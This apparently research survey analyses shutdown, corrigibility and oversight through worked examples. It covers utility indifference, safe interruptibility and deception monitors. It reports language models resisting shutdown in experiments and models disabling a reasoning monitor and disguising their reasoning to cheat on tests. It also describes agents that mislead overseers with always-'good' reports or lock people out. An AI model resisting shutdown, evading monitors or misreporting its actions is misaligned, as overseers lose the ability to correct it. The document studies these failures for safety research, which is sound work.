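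*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes H's beliefs in terms of features she cares about, because people do not usually form beliefs about every possible sequence of states. Her feedback is then interpreted as a response to what she believes happened. In an earlier experiment, evaluators watching a video thought a robot hand had grasped a ball when the hand was only in front of the ball. If the learner accounts for this mistake, it can treat their approval as evidence that they value grasping.

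The inference is unambiguous if H's beliefs across different observations linearly span the space of possible feature combinations. In the example with the vase behind the door, H scores every delivery at 1 point because she thinks there is a 70% chance the delivery was clean and a 30% chance the vase broke. The learner cannot work out the values of the two outcomes from these scores alone. If she also sees some clean deliveries from inside the room and scores them at 10, the learner can calculate that a broken vase is worth (1 − 0.7 × 10)/0.3 = −20, provided it knows that she assumed a 30% chance of breakage. Lang and Forré propose using large pretrained models to represent such beliefs, but leave testing to future work.

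*RLHS* (2025) addresses a related problem, in which a person mispredicts the consequences of an interaction with an AI system. The harm may appear only after she has given feedback and acted on the system's advice, so modelling what she could see during the conversation would not be enough.

*Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead adds a monitor that reads the full record of the agent's actions and a verifier that checks the monitor's claims. The monitor scores $c$ for exposing a real deception, 0 for correctly reporting no deception and $-c$ for a mistake. The agent's payoff is the evaluator's reward minus $\lambda$ times the monitor's score. If the verifier is perfect and the penalty outweighs what the agent could gain from the evaluator's errors, the monitor reports correctly in every equilibrium and the agent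 does not deceive.

In the installation example with 50% success, hiding errors looks 1 point better than honest logging. If the monitor exposes every hidden failure and $c$ is 1, an agent that hides errors loses $\lambda$ in half its runs, so honest logging is better for any $\lambda$ above 2. The theorem requires $\lambda$ above 3, which is stricter than necessary.

The result now assumes perfect observation by the monitor and the verifier instead of the evaluator. Li and colleagues relax this assumption by allowing the verifier's average score to be wrong by less than $c/2$, with a correspondingly stricter condition on the penalty. But the error must stay below this limit for every possible record and claim, so a verifier that is accurate on nearly everything still violates the condition if it consistently rejects true claims about one kind of deception.

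They also trained models with 4 to 8 billion parameters on role-playing, search and shopping tasks. Their method reduced deception by 26.0% more than the strongest alternative on role-playing, and improved task success without deception by up to 39.8% on the other tasks. The gains remained when a weaker model monitored a stronger one.

### A report from an agent with its own goal

Suppose A does not share H's payoff and wants only for its action to go ahead. In the lottery from the off-switch game, the action is worth +4 with probability 0.7 and −6 with probability 0.3. A knows which value is correct, but H has only A's report. If A acts only with H's permission and stops whenever she tells it to, it is perfectly obedient.

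An A that always reports "good" never has to stop. H trusts the report and allows every action, so she averages 1.0 instead of the 2.8 she would get if she knew the truth. If good and bad actions are equally likely, she averages −1.0. A sceptical H can ignore the report and decide from the odds, which protects her from a loss but does not give her the missing information:

| What H relies on | 70% good actions | 50% good actions |
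|---|---|---|
| An honest report | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| A report that is always "good" | 1.0 | −1.0 |
| The odds alone | 1.0 | 0 |
| Her own gauge, right 80% of the time | 1.88 | 1.0 |

At the 70% odds, H gains nothing from scepticism, because she would allow the action anyway. At even odds, scepticism reduces her loss to zero, but she also gives up every good action. She does better in both cases with her own gauge, if A cannot tamper with it.

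A can also get past a sceptical H by telling the truth some of the time. Suppose A's actions are equally likely to be good (worth 4 to H) or bad (worth −6), and A reports all the good ones and two-thirds of the bad ones as good. If H knows this rule, she knows that a "good" report is right 60% of the time. An action reported as good is then worth 0.6 × 4 − 0.4 × 6 = 0 on average, so she has no reason to refuse it. If A were slightly more honest, she would have a reason to accept, and A would get about 83% of its actions approved while H gained almost nothing. H's beliefs are calibrated in both cases, so calibration alone does not make a report useful to her.

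When A always reports "good" to a trusting H, it never disobeys her because she never asks it to stop. It would stop if she asked. A therefore counts as safe under a requirement that covers only its response to requests, but not under Thorstad's version of the shutdown problem, which also requires that an agent not try to prevent such requests. If an action is equally likely to be good or bad, the trusting H also lacks vigilance, the condition that she asks for shutdown whenever her observations make it the better choice in expectation. If an action has a 70% chance of being good, she meets that condition, but three actions in ten still harm her.

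### Two shutdown tests on language models

Thorstad describes a 2026 experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, who gave thirteen language models a series of mathematics problems that the models fetched one at a time by running a command. Partway through, the models received a warning that running the command again would start a script to shut them down. A model counted as resisting if it still answered later problems.

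Thorstad reports that the three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. An instruction to comply with shutdown reduced the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 67% with a clearer version of the instruction, and to 2% when it was told that shutdown took priority over every other instruction. Google DeepMind's interpretability team later eliminated the remaining resistance in three models, either by explaining that they should keep running the command in order to shut down or by explaining the reason for the shutdown.

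Thorstad objects that the experiment used a single task with no significant harm at stake, and that resistance after clear instructions mostly came from one model. These are good reasons not to treat the rates as estimates of how models would behave in a catastrophe. The experiment does show that some models will circumvent a shutdown they expect. But the shutdown did not depend on a supervisor's judgement of the models' work, so they could not have avoided it with a reassuring report.

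Biyani and colleagues tested a wider range of tasks with ShutdownMod. They took 50 tasks or recorded sessions from each of three collections, cut each record at ten points, and inserted six kinds of shutdown request, which gave 63,000 responses across seven models. When models had a tool for checking signatures, they failed to comply in 0.8% of cases on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software bugs to fix, and in 1.4% on SWE-chat, a collection of real developer conversations. GPT-5.6-Sol and Fable 5 failed in at most 0.3% of cases on each of the three collections.

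Compliance differed greatly between some types of request. On SWE-chat, Qwen 3.8 27B failed to comply with 18.2% of direct requests to stop, compared with 6.1% of requests overall. Some models also misread the purpose of a request. When told that it had used 95% of its token budget and must stop, Kimi K3 wrote that it needed to apply its fix quickly before the budget ran out.

In these tests, the models could see the earlier conversation, the request and, if they asked for it, the result of the signature check. The controller could see their replies and blocked any command they tried to run on the benchmark tasks. It inserted the request whatever the models had done or reported, so they could not stop it from arriving. Biyani and colleagues acknowledge that an agent would score as fully compliant if it manipulated its operator into never asking for shutdown.

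The models may also have been able to tell that they were being tested. Biyani and colleagues asked two other language models to estimate the probability that each transcript came from an evaluation. The estimates averaged 0.975 for Terminal-Bench 2 and 0.788 for SWE-chat, compared with 0.807 for transcripts from real use. A model with its own goal could comply when it recognised a test and behave differently in real use, though these estimates do not show whether the tested models recognised the tests.

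Biyani and colleagues suggest letting agents influence whether and when a request is sent, for example by putting the shutdown mechanism inside the task environment. To catch an A that always reports "good", a test would also need a supervisor who relies on the agent's reports and an experimenter who knows which actions were harmful. The experimenter could then count the requests the agent refused and the harmful actions the supervisor never tried to stop. In the lottery with even odds, this A would refuse no requests, and half of its actions would be harmful.

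## Utility indifference: an agent that must read the shutdown signal correctly

In the off-switch games, A defers because H's decision helps A reach a goal they share. Utility indifference does not need a shared goal. It adjusts A's utility function so that A neither gains nor loses by being shut down, and therefore has no reason to interfere with the switch.

In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) proposed the method for an AI whose motives its designers do not fully understand. In his example, a person sits in a room with a finger on a detonator, ready to blow up the AI at the slightest hint that it is turning against humanity. An AI that planned to turn against humanity would normally first take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person. But if it valued being blown up exactly as much as succeeding, this extra step would only add ways for the plan to fail.

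Suppose success is worth 100 to the AI, and failure or destruction is worth 0. A plan that ignores the detonator has a 5% chance of failing for other reasons, and a plan that seizes it first has a 10% chance. If the person is sure to notice and press the detonator, an ordinary AI expects 0 from the first plan and 90 from the second. An indifferent AI expects 95 and 90, so it leaves the detonator alone. It still turns against humanity, so the person still has to notice in order to stop it.

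To get this indifference, Armstrong takes an event $X$ that decides whether the explosives go off ($X=1$) or not ($X=0$), and groups together all possible worlds that share the same history up to $X$. For a group $E$, let $U(E_1)$ and $U(E_0)$ be the AI's average utility in the worlds where $X$ is 1 and 0. In worlds with $X=1$, a corrected utility $v$ replaces the original utility $u$:

$$v(\omega) = u(\omega) - U(E_1) + U(E_0)$$

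The average of $v$ over the worlds with $X=1$ is then $U(E_0)$, the same as over the worlds with $X=0$. The AI's decisions before $X$ therefore don't depend on how likely an explosion is. The designers must be able to edit the utility function and identify $X$, but they don't need to understand the rest.

Armstrong recommends making $X$ a quantum measurement that almost always sets off the explosives. If the AI could work out beforehand that $X=0$ was impossible, the correction would divide zero by zero. The method therefore needs an event whose outcome the AI cannot foresee.

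### The correcting term

Soares and colleagues apply the idea to a shutdown button. A takes an action $a_1$, receives an observation $o$, and takes a final action $a_2$. Its designers supply a utility function $U_N$ for normal work, which may contain mistakes, and another, $U_S$, that rewards shutting down. They combine the two as follows:

$$U(a_1,o,a_2)=\begin{cases}U_N(a_1,o,a_2) & \text{if } o\notin \text{Press}\\ U_S(a_1,o,a_2)+f(a_1) & \text{if } o\in \text{Press}\end{cases}$$

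The correcting term $f$ has to make A expect the same utility in both cases, whatever its first action. Setting the two averages equal and solving for $f$ gives

$$f(a_1)=\mathbb{E}[U_N\mid O\notin\text{Press};a_1]-\mathbb{E}[U_S\mid O\in\text{Press};a_1]$$

The first part adds the utility A would have expected from carrying on, and the second subtracts the utility it expects from shutting down. A's expected utility is then $\mathbb{E}[U_N\mid O\notin\text{Press};a_1]$ whether or not there is a press, so the probability of a press no longer affects A's choice of $a_1$.

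In the box example, a delivery is worth 10, H presses with probability 0.3, and $U_S$ gives 0 for stopping and −5 for delivering anyway. If the robot leaves the switch alone, $f$ is 10 − 0 = 10, and the robot expects 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (0 + 10) = 10. If it gives up 1 point to make a press very unlikely or to frighten H into pressing, it expects 9 whether or not H presses, so it leaves both the switch and H alone. When the signal arrives, stopping is worth 0 + 10 = 10 and delivering is worth −5 + 10 = 5, so the robot stops.

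### Two meanings of "pressed"

Press is a set of A's observations. If the button's wire is dead, the formula therefore stays at $U_N$ even when A can see on a camera that H is pressing the button, unless the designers included that camera image in Press.

One could instead define the press as H's physical act, which A then has to infer. Let $b$ be the probability A assigns to a press given everything it has observed. The correcting term is the same whatever A does next, so A can ignore it when choosing its final action. Stopping is worth 0 and delivering is worth $10(1-b)-5b$, so A stops only if $b$ is above two-thirds. If the wire is reliable, a signal is enough to raise $b$ above that threshold. But if forged signals arrived in more than 21% of the runs in which H had not pressed, A would ignore all signals, including genuine ones.

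| | Press means a signal received | Press means H's act |
|---|---|---|
| H presses, wire dead | A carries on | A carries on unless other evidence convinces it |
| Nobody presses, forged signal | A stops | A stops if it finds the signal convincing |
| A sees H press on camera, wire dead | A carries on | A stops |

Armstrong's $X$ is an event in the world, so his version is closer to the second column. The second reading is a closer match to what H cares about, but it makes A's behavior depend on A's beliefs about H, the wire and possible impostors.

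### The broken wire

Suppose the robot discovers that the wire from the button is dead and that it would lose 1 point by mending it. If Press is a set of observations, leaving the wire alone is worth 10 and mending it is worth 9, so the robot leaves it alone. It would do the same if mending the wire lost it only a hundredth of a point, because the correcting term makes a run with a signal worth as much as a run without one.

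In the vase example, suppose that H can see the vase but $U_N$ omits it. She averages 7 with a working wire, because she stops the robot when necessary, and 1 with a dead wire. Repairing the wire would raise her average from 1 to 6 but lower the robot's from 10 to 9.

Soares and colleagues prove the general result that if one action is even slightly better than another under $U_N$ when no signal arrives, A prefers it, however much worse it is under $U_S$ when a signal does arrive. In their example, an agent writing software for heavy machinery will not accept the slightest inconvenience to make the machines obey a shutdown command, even if $U_S$ imposes a severe penalty when they don't, because the correcting term cancels the penalty. Carey adds that a naive version of indifference need not remove A's incentive to bypass the button or to turn itself into an agent without one.

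This falls short of what the researchers wanted. Soares and colleagues describe a corrigible agent as one that tends to repair broken safety measures, or at least report them, though their five formal requirements do not include this. According to Arbital's *Utility indifference*, one aim of the method is for the AI to want to preserve the switch.

If the press is defined as H's act, the same cancellation as before makes A value a first action by the average of $U_N$ *in the runs where H does not press*. But the final action still depends on $b$, so the penalty in $U_S$ for delivering after a press now matters. The table gives the robot's valuations when it knows that the wire is dead and that H presses 30% of the time. The camera always shows a real press, but it shows a false one in 10% of the runs without a press.

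| Robot's first action | Press means a signal received | H's act, penalty 5 | H's act, penalty 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | **10** | **10** | 0 |
| Mend the wire, at a cost of 1 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Switch on a free camera | **10** | 9 | 9 |
| Lock H out of the room, at a cost of 0.5 | 9.5 | 9.5 | **9.5** |

With a penalty of 5, the robot delivers if it has no evidence about the button. The camera can only make it stop unnecessarily, so it would give up as much as 1 point to keep the camera off. The theorem that free information never hurts does not apply to H here, because the correcting term depends on whether the robot looks.

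With a penalty of 30, a robot without evidence of whether H has pressed stops, since the expected utility of continuing is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 30 = −2. This gives it a reason to mend the wire, because it could then continue whenever H hasn't pressed. But locking H out would also let it continue, and would use up half as much utility. Once the agent cannot see the press, the correcting term no longer makes it indifferent to how likely a press is.

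### Acting as if the press will not come

Even if the shutdown signal always reaches A correctly, A chooses its first action as though no signal will arrive. Soares and colleagues show how A can exploit this. Suppose a fair coin toss is worth 10 to A if it lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If A only watches, it expects 5. If it builds a mechanical arm that presses the button on tails, it expects 10, even though the odds of heads are unchanged, because the button then stays unpressed only on heads. A also gains by removing anything that would press the button after good news, including any inclination H has to press it.

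The fault can appear without an arm, because an observant H creates the same correlation. Suppose $U_N$ now counts the vase correctly, and the robot can either go to the door or take a longer route that is worth 8 and endangers nothing. If H presses whenever there is a vase, no signal means the doorway is clear. The robot therefore values the door at 10 and chooses it, although the door's true average value, counting H's interruptions, is 7. If H saw nothing and never pressed, the robot would value the door at 1 and take the longer route. The robot switches to the door once H catches more than five vases in six, so improving H's observation can make A's first move worse.

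Armstrong's quantum measurement avoids both problems if it comes between the press and the shutdown. On tails, the arm triggers the measurement, and in the rare case where the measurement prevents the shutdown, the coin still shows tails. The correction is therefore 0 instead of 10, and A gains nothing by using the arm. At the door, a robot that was not shut down would know that H had pressed and would stop by itself, so the door is worth 7 and the longer route is worth more. However, the designers have to accept a shutdown mechanism that occasionally does nothing and an agent that plans for those occasions.

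### Events that A can only estimate

Later researchers tried to keep the benefits of indifference without these faults, some by changing what A learns from interruptions, others by changing its rewards. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, took the second approach and placed A in a partially observable world. They define an event by assigning a number between 0 and 1 to each complete history of A's observations and actions. If the history does not settle whether the event happened, the number is the event's probability given that history.

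This deals with hidden events, but it moves the assumption into A's model of the world. Armstrong and O'Rourke assume that A knows the true model, and add that if its model is wrong, designers must apply the methods to A's own model. Suppose a robot believes that its wire fails once in a thousand times, but the wire is dead. When no signal arrives, the robot lowers its probability of a press from 0.3 to about 1 in 2,300, so it would carry on even if the penalty for ignoring H were 1,000 points.

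The running example is a robot at a concert that gives wristbands to adults and later serves drinks to anyone wearing one. Half the visitors are adults, and a visitor's appearance correctly indicates their age group two times in three. The robot loses a point for each visitor it asks for identification. A human checks 1% of the other visitors, and the robot also loses a point each time the human has to correct its mistake. If the robot gives wristbands only to people who look old enough, it earns about 0.50 points per visitor. If it gives one to everybody, it earns 0.99, because it can sell more drinks.

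One remedy instead bases the drinks reward on whether the visitor *would* have a wristband if the robot had always asked for identification. This amounts to whether the visitor is an adult, which the robot cannot influence, so it no longer has an incentive to cheat. It gives wristbands and drinks to the people it believes are adults. But a third of the under-age visitors look old enough, and nearly all of those still get a drink.

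Another remedy deliberately makes the robot act on a false assumption. If the robot earns rewards only when a human checks identification, it behaves as though a human always will. This works only while the robot can't tell who will go unchecked. If it learned that no human was checking that evening, it would have no reward to guide it. Like Armstrong's quantum event, the method requires the robot not to observe something.

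### A car factory with a stop button

*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2019) puts the reward function inside the simulated world, where the agent or others can change it. The agent runs a car factory. Petrol cars earn 2 points each until people press a button and −2 afterwards, while electric cars always earn 1. An ordinary agent diverts resources from production to lobbying people to delay the press. Holtman adds a correcting term at the moment of the press, equal to the value of continuing with the old goal minus the value of switching to the new one, and the agent no longer lobbies.

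The reward function uses sensor functions such as "button just pressed", and Holtman assumes that these "do what they say they do". He sets aside the possibility that something deceives the sensors.

The agent still acts as if no press will come. In one simulation, it knows exactly when people will press, yet it stops production one step earlier to build a petrol line it will never use. In another, a process will disable electric car production after the press, and the agent could prevent this by giving up one car but doesn't. Holtman therefore adds a sixth requirement to the five from 2015: A must maintain the sensors and actuators it needs for a minimally successful shutdown. He enforces it with a penalty of 10,000 points whenever an agent *already pursuing the new goal* could no longer reach a minimum score. With this penalty, the agent gives up the car to protect electric car production.

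The penalty protects what A needs after the switch, such as the electric car line. It does not protect the button's wire, because an agent that has already switched goals would score equally well without it. Holtman relies on physical design to protect the button itself. The agent leaves the button alone if disabling or pressing it would reduce that step's production by 1%, but does one or the other if that would raise production by 1%.

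His most useful suggestion for the broken wire is to reverse the signal. An operations centre regularly sends a signed message that permits A to continue, and A treats silence as a button press. In the vase example, if the link broke, H would lose her deliveries and score 0, compared with 1 for a robot that pushes through every door and 7 for a working link. She would be slightly worse off than with the robot that pushes through every door, but much better off if a mistake lost her 200 points instead of 20. A must not be able to forge the messages easily, and the centre must know when to stop sending them.

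### A free way to refuse

*Corrigibility Transformation* first lets A refuse any shutdown or change of goal without penalty, so A has no reason to use resources to prevent requests. It then changes the reward so that each action earns what it would have been worth if A had refused every request, plus a small bonus if A accepts them. A receives this reward after choosing the action but before carrying it out, and does not consider later rewards.

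| Robot's choice | Original value | Transformed value, with a bonus of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the switch alone, refuse | **10** | 10 |
| Leave the switch alone, accept | 7 | **10.1** |
| Jam the switch, refuse | 9 | 9 |
| Jam the switch, accept | 9 | 9.1 |

The bonus depends on A's choice to accept, not on whether a request arrives, so A has no reason to provoke one. The paper extends its main theorem to partially observable worlds, provided A can fully observe its own goal. It therefore requires A to know less about the outside world than Holtman's construction does.

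The robot still accepts only requests that arrive through designated channels. Repairing a dead channel for 1 point would lower the robot's best value from 10.1 to 9.1, so it does not repair it. According to a footnote in the paper, the method also does not strictly discourage actions that block requests without losing utility, and designers should ensure that disrupting the channels loses at least a little.

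### Agents that ignore how long they will run

Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, does without the correcting term. He calls a possible life of the agent, from start to shutdown, a trajectory. His agents have preferences only between trajectories of the same length. He defines preference by behaviour, so an agent prefers one option to another if it always chooses the first, and lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random.

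An ordinary utility function cannot produce this pattern. If A lacked a preference between a short life and a long one because both had the same utility, any improvement to the long one would make A prefer it. Thornley compares his agents to someone who picks at random between pistachio and mint ice cream, and also between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, but always chooses mint with chocolate chips over plain mint.

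Thornley proves that, under some further conditions, such an agent maximises expected utility while ignoring the probabilities of different lengths. It acts as though certain that it could not affect its chance of shutdown at any moment. Jamming the switch for 1 point makes the box robot worse off in a long life and no better off in a short one, so the robot leaves the switch alone. For the same reason, it does not mend the wire for 1 point.

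The length of a trajectory depends on when A actually shuts down, so the definition has no signal for A to misread. A also doesn't need to know how likely a press is. But the definition only keeps A from resisting shutdown, so something else has to shut A down when H asks.

Partial observation helps the training. The trainers want A to randomise, so they give it less reward for choosing the same length repeatedly and hide which lengths it chose before. A has to randomise because it can't see its earlier choices, which it could otherwise use to rotate through the lengths.

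Thorstad objects that this neutrality makes an agent forgo gains. In his example, taken from work by Carissa Cullen and colleagues, an agent collecting coins can press a button that gives it three more steps. A neutral agent presses it only about half the time, however many coins the extra steps would bring. *Corrigibility Transformation* raises the separate objection that the agent treats even a tiny chance of surviving a shutdown command as a certainty. Both problems come from ignoring probabilities, which also removes A's motive to resist.

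### Shutdown only when it matters

Thorstad proposes a narrower requirement. In specified circumstances $C$, A should shut down on request and should not try to prevent such requests. Otherwise, it should pursue its goals competently. For arguments about existential risk, $C$ covers the cases in which A's actions would lead to an existential catastrophe.

Somebody has to recognise $C$. If A obeys every request, H must recognise the danger in order to ask, but A need not. If A may refuse requests outside $C$, A must recognise the danger too. Anyone testing A against this requirement also needs to know which test cases belong to $C$.

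The request itself could help, since Thorstad expects it to raise A's estimate of the harm in continuing. Suppose one task in a thousand would end in catastrophe, and H asks for shutdown in 90% of those cases and in 5% of the harmless ones. After a request, the probability of catastrophe is about 1.8%. If A stopped only when catastrophe was more likely than not, it would ignore the request. If A weighed the stakes, it would stop when the catastrophe was more than about 56 times as bad as finishing the task was good. If H asked for shutdown in only 10% of the catastrophic cases, and still in 5% of the harmless ones, the catastrophe would have to be about 500 times as bad.

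For a true catastrophe, either ratio is easy to exceed, which supports Thorstad's argument if A weighs the loss as people would. Indifference methods do not require A to care about the loss. Thorstad also drops the ban on causing shutdown requests, because he does not assume that it is bad for an agent to encourage its own shutdown when its actions would be catastrophic. A could then raise the alarm if it saw a danger that H had missed, whereas an indifferent A would not give up any utility to do so.

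### A press at the wrong time

Soares and colleagues' proofs allow any relation between the state of the world and the signal. They hold equally for an H who sees everything and for an H who sees nothing. Take the indifferent robot with a working wire and a $U_N$ that omits the vase. It obeys every signal and never interferes with the switch, yet H's average payoff varies widely:

| When H presses | H's average payoff |
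|---|---|
| Whenever there is a vase | 7 |
| Never | 1 |
| At random, in 30% of runs | 0.7 |
| Only when there is no vase | −6 |

The later methods do not require a well-timed button press either. Holtman considers it an advantage that his agents are indifferent to how long society takes to discover and correct unwanted behaviour. They have no reason to prolong the delay, but also none to shorten it.

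*Corrigibility Transformation* reports an experiment in which three language models had to write code for tests they could pass only by cheating. A fourth model monitored their reasoning, and the models were told they would be shut down before producing any code if it detected an intention to cheat. When the models could disable the monitor, they did so 73% of the time. With a prompt describing the transformed goal, they did so 1% of the time, and attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from 17% to 0.1%.

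The models still cheated in 92% of cases. The monitor caught 99.9% of the cheating, so a working shutdown would have stopped almost all of it. If the monitor had missed half of it, equally compliant models would have delivered dishonest code in about 46% of cases.

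## Safe interruptibility: learning when different states look the same

Utility indifference changes how A values a button press. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) instead leaves A's reward alone and examines how interruptions affect an agent that is still learning. In its example, a warehouse robot earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors or 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it rains, H shuts the robot down and carries it inside, so the robot earns nothing. Carrying boxes then yields 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay indoors, even though H set the rewards correctly and wanted the boxes carried.

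The term "safe interruptibility" is narrower than it sounds. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines interruptibility as the operators' ability to pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point, without the agent being able to tamper with the mechanisms for doing so. Orseau and Armstrong assume that operators can stop A and ask whether stopping it distorts what it learns.

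### The interruption scheme

An interruption scheme has three parts:

- The initiation function $I$ takes A's history of actions and observations and gives a number from 0 to 1 for whether an interruption should start.
- The number $\theta_t$, also from 0 to 1, scales the probability that the interruption takes effect at time $t$.
- The interruption policy $\pi^{INT}$ replaces A's own policy $\pi$ during the interruption, for example by making a robot step back from a cliff.

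After a history $h$, A takes action $a$ with probability

$$\theta_t I(h)\,\pi^{INT}(a\mid h) + (1-\theta_t I(h))\,\pi(a\mid h)$$

A's policy $\pi$ is safely interruptible if, for every $I$ and every $\pi^{INT}$, some sequence of $\theta_t$ rising to 1 lets A learn to act optimally for a world in which no further interruption takes effect. This means that the gap in value between the best policy and $\pi$ must shrink to zero along the histories A experiences, including interruptions. A weaker version requires only that the average gap over time shrink to zero.

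An agent that takes interruptions into account when maximising reward does not meet this definition. In Orseau and Armstrong's counterexample, the reward at each step counts half as much as the reward at the step before. A can stay put and earn 0.9 per step, worth 1.8 in total, or move to a second state and earn 1 per step, worth 2. Interruptions occur only in the second state, where they force A to take an action that earns nothing. If they take effect at least half the time, moving is worth at most 1.75, so A stays put and H never interrupts it again.

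### Why Q-learning passes

Q-learning is a standard algorithm that keeps a table of estimates $Q(s,a)$, one for each action in each state. After taking action $a$ in state $s$, receiving reward $r$ and arriving in state $s'$, A moves the estimate a little towards

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

where $\gamma$ is the weight on the next step. The argument that interruptions do not bias the table has five steps:

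1. A takes action $a$ in state $s$, either by its own choice or because $\pi^{INT}$ imposed it.
2. The probabilities of $r$ and $s'$ depend only on $s$ and $a$, so they are the same in both cases.
3. The update uses the best action in $s'$, whatever A actually does there.
4. Interruptions therefore change how often A updates each entry, but not the value it moves towards.
5. If A updates every entry infinitely often, the table converges to the correct values.

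The last step is the reason for $\theta_t$. If interruptions always took effect, A might never try some actions. One of Orseau and Armstrong's schedules lowers both the rate of random exploration and the rate of ignored interruptions in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of visits to a state. With both constants of proportionality set to 1, A ignores 10% of interruptions at the hundredth visit and 1% at the ten-thousandth. The chance that A explores without interruption is then at least $1/n$, which falls slowly enough for A to try every action infinitely often. But H has to accept that the button sometimes does nothing while A is learning.

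Sarsa, a similar algorithm, uses the action A takes in $s'$ instead of the best one. Its estimates therefore include the effect of later interruptions, and it does not meet the definition. Orseau and Armstrong fix this by drawing the next action in the update from A's own policy, even when $\pi^{INT}$ is in control.

In *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, Langlois and Everitt (2021) extend the result for Q-learning to any alteration of A's actions, including alterations that depend on A's policy. One drawback they point out is that an agent that learns as though nothing will alter its actions has no reason to avoid damage to its own motors.

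### Where the state becomes visible

Orseau and Armstrong define interruptions for agents that see only a history of observations. They introduce the perfect-observation assumption when they turn to Q-learning, writing that the next observation, "now called a state", depends only on the current state and action. Step 2 requires this assumption. Their numbered assumptions cover the number of states, the ability to reach each state from every other, the size of rewards and the learning rate. They don't list full observability because calling the observation a state already assumes it.

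For simplicity, Orseau and Armstrong also let the interruption rule depend only on the current state, though they note in a footnote that most of the results don't need this restriction. But even in the general definition, $I$ takes only A's history as input. If H reacts to something A cannot see, her decision enters the scheme only through a signal that A receives. They say that $I$ and $\theta_t$ describe A's response to the button, not the probability that H presses it.

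### Two loading bays

Suppose a delivery robot arrives at one of two loading bays that look the same to it. "Go" means unloading, which earns +1 in the east bay and −1 in the west bay. "Stay" means waiting for help, which earns 0.2 in either bay. The robot does not choose its route and keeps no memory of it. If 70% of its runs lead to the east bay, "go" earns 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 on average, which is more than "stay" earns. Q-learning therefore learns to choose "go", the right action for a robot that cannot tell the bays apart.

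The route to the east bay crosses a busy road, and H sends the robot home on four of every seven eastbound runs. Out of 100 runs, 30 now reach the east bay and 30 reach the west bay. "Go" is worth 0 on average, so the robot learns "stay". If H stopped interrupting, the robot would earn 0.2 per run by staying instead of the 0.4 it could earn by going. H's interruptions have changed what the robot learned, although she never interrupted it at a bay.

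The opposite error is more dangerous. Suppose half the runs lead to each bay, so the robot should stay. Suppose also that H sends the robot home on two-thirds of the westbound runs to prevent mistakes. Three-quarters of the robot's arrivals are then in the east bay, so it learns "go".

| Runs bound for the east bay | Runs that H interrupts | Arrivals in the east bay | Learned value of "go" | Robot learns | Average per run once H stops interrupting |
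|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | None | 70% | 0.4 | Go | 0.4 |
| 70% | 4 in 7 eastbound | 50% | 0 | Stay | 0.2 |
| 50% | None | 50% | 0 | Stay | 0.2 |
| 50% | 2 in 3 westbound | 75% | 0.5 | Go | 0 |

In the last row, H's supervision has taught the robot a policy that is safe only while she supervises it.

This dependence was known long before anyone defined safe interruptibility. Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan (1994), in *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes*, studied Q-learning in worlds where several states produce the same observation. In a fully observed world, the policy A follows while learning does not affect the final estimates, as long as A keeps trying everything. Singh and colleagues write that "no algorithm for POMDPs can retain that advantage". They prove that if A follows a fixed policy that tries every action, Q-learning converges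 to

$$Q(o,a)=\sum_s P(s\mid o,a)\Big[R(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{o'}P(o'\mid s,a)\max_{a'}Q(o',a')\Big]$$

where $P(s\mid o,a)$ is how often the hidden state is $s$ when A sees $o$ and takes action $a$. These weights depend on the policy A follows while learning, and interruptions are part of that policy.

The 1996 survey *Reinforcement Learning* reports that Q-learning copes well with small departures from full observability, but Singh and colleagues show that confusing just two states can be arbitrarily bad. In their example, the right action in each state earns 1 and moves the agent to the other state, where the other action is right. A wrong action loses 1 and leaves the agent where it is. With a discount factor of $\gamma$ = 0.9, an agent that sees the state gets a total discounted reward of 10, while one that always takes the same action gets at most −8.

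### A human who sees more than the agent

H can also bias the estimates by interrupting at the bay itself. Sinha, Geist and Mahajan (2025), in *Convergence of regularized agent-state-based Q-learning in POMDPs*, prove a modern version of the 1994 result for agents with some memory. In their model, A chooses actions using only its memory, so its choice gives no information about the hidden state beyond what its memory already gives. An H who can see the bay breaks this condition.

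Suppose the two bays are equally common and the robot tries "go" half the time in each. When the robot tries "go" in the west bay, H replaces it with "stay" 90% of the time. The robot is therefore in the east bay ten out of every eleven times it unloads. It learns that "go" is worth 0.82, when the true average is 0. As $\theta_t$ rises and H's interventions become more reliable, the estimate approaches 1. If H could not see the bay and interrupted at random, the estimate would stay at 0. H's extra information, which made deference worthwhile in the off-switch game, biases the robot's learning here.

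### Several learners

*Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) extends safe interruptibility to groups of agents. In its example, Adam rides in a self-driving car on a narrow road, with Bob's car behind. Adam often takes over and brakes, which slows both cars, but he doesn't dare brake when Bob's car is close, so Bob's car learns to follow too closely. Adam still has full control of his own car, but he can no longer use that control safely.

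Agents that keep adapting to one another may never settle on an optimal policy, so El Mhamdi and colleagues drop the requirement that agents learn one. Instead, they require that agents keep exploring everything and that the next update does not depend on $\theta_t$, given the current estimates, the state and the action. They explicitly state that the environment is "fully observable". Q-learners that also see one another's actions then satisfy the definition.

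Q-learners that see only their own actions are not safely interruptible. In El Mhamdi and colleagues' counterexample, two agents each choose 0 or 1 and earn a point if they match. The second agent currently prefers 1 and explores 20% of the time, so it plays 0 in 10% of rounds. If interruptions force it to play 1 in 90% of rounds, it plays 0 in only 1%. The first agent therefore learns a lower value for playing 0, although the game has not changed. The second agent's move acts as a hidden state, as the bay did for the robot.

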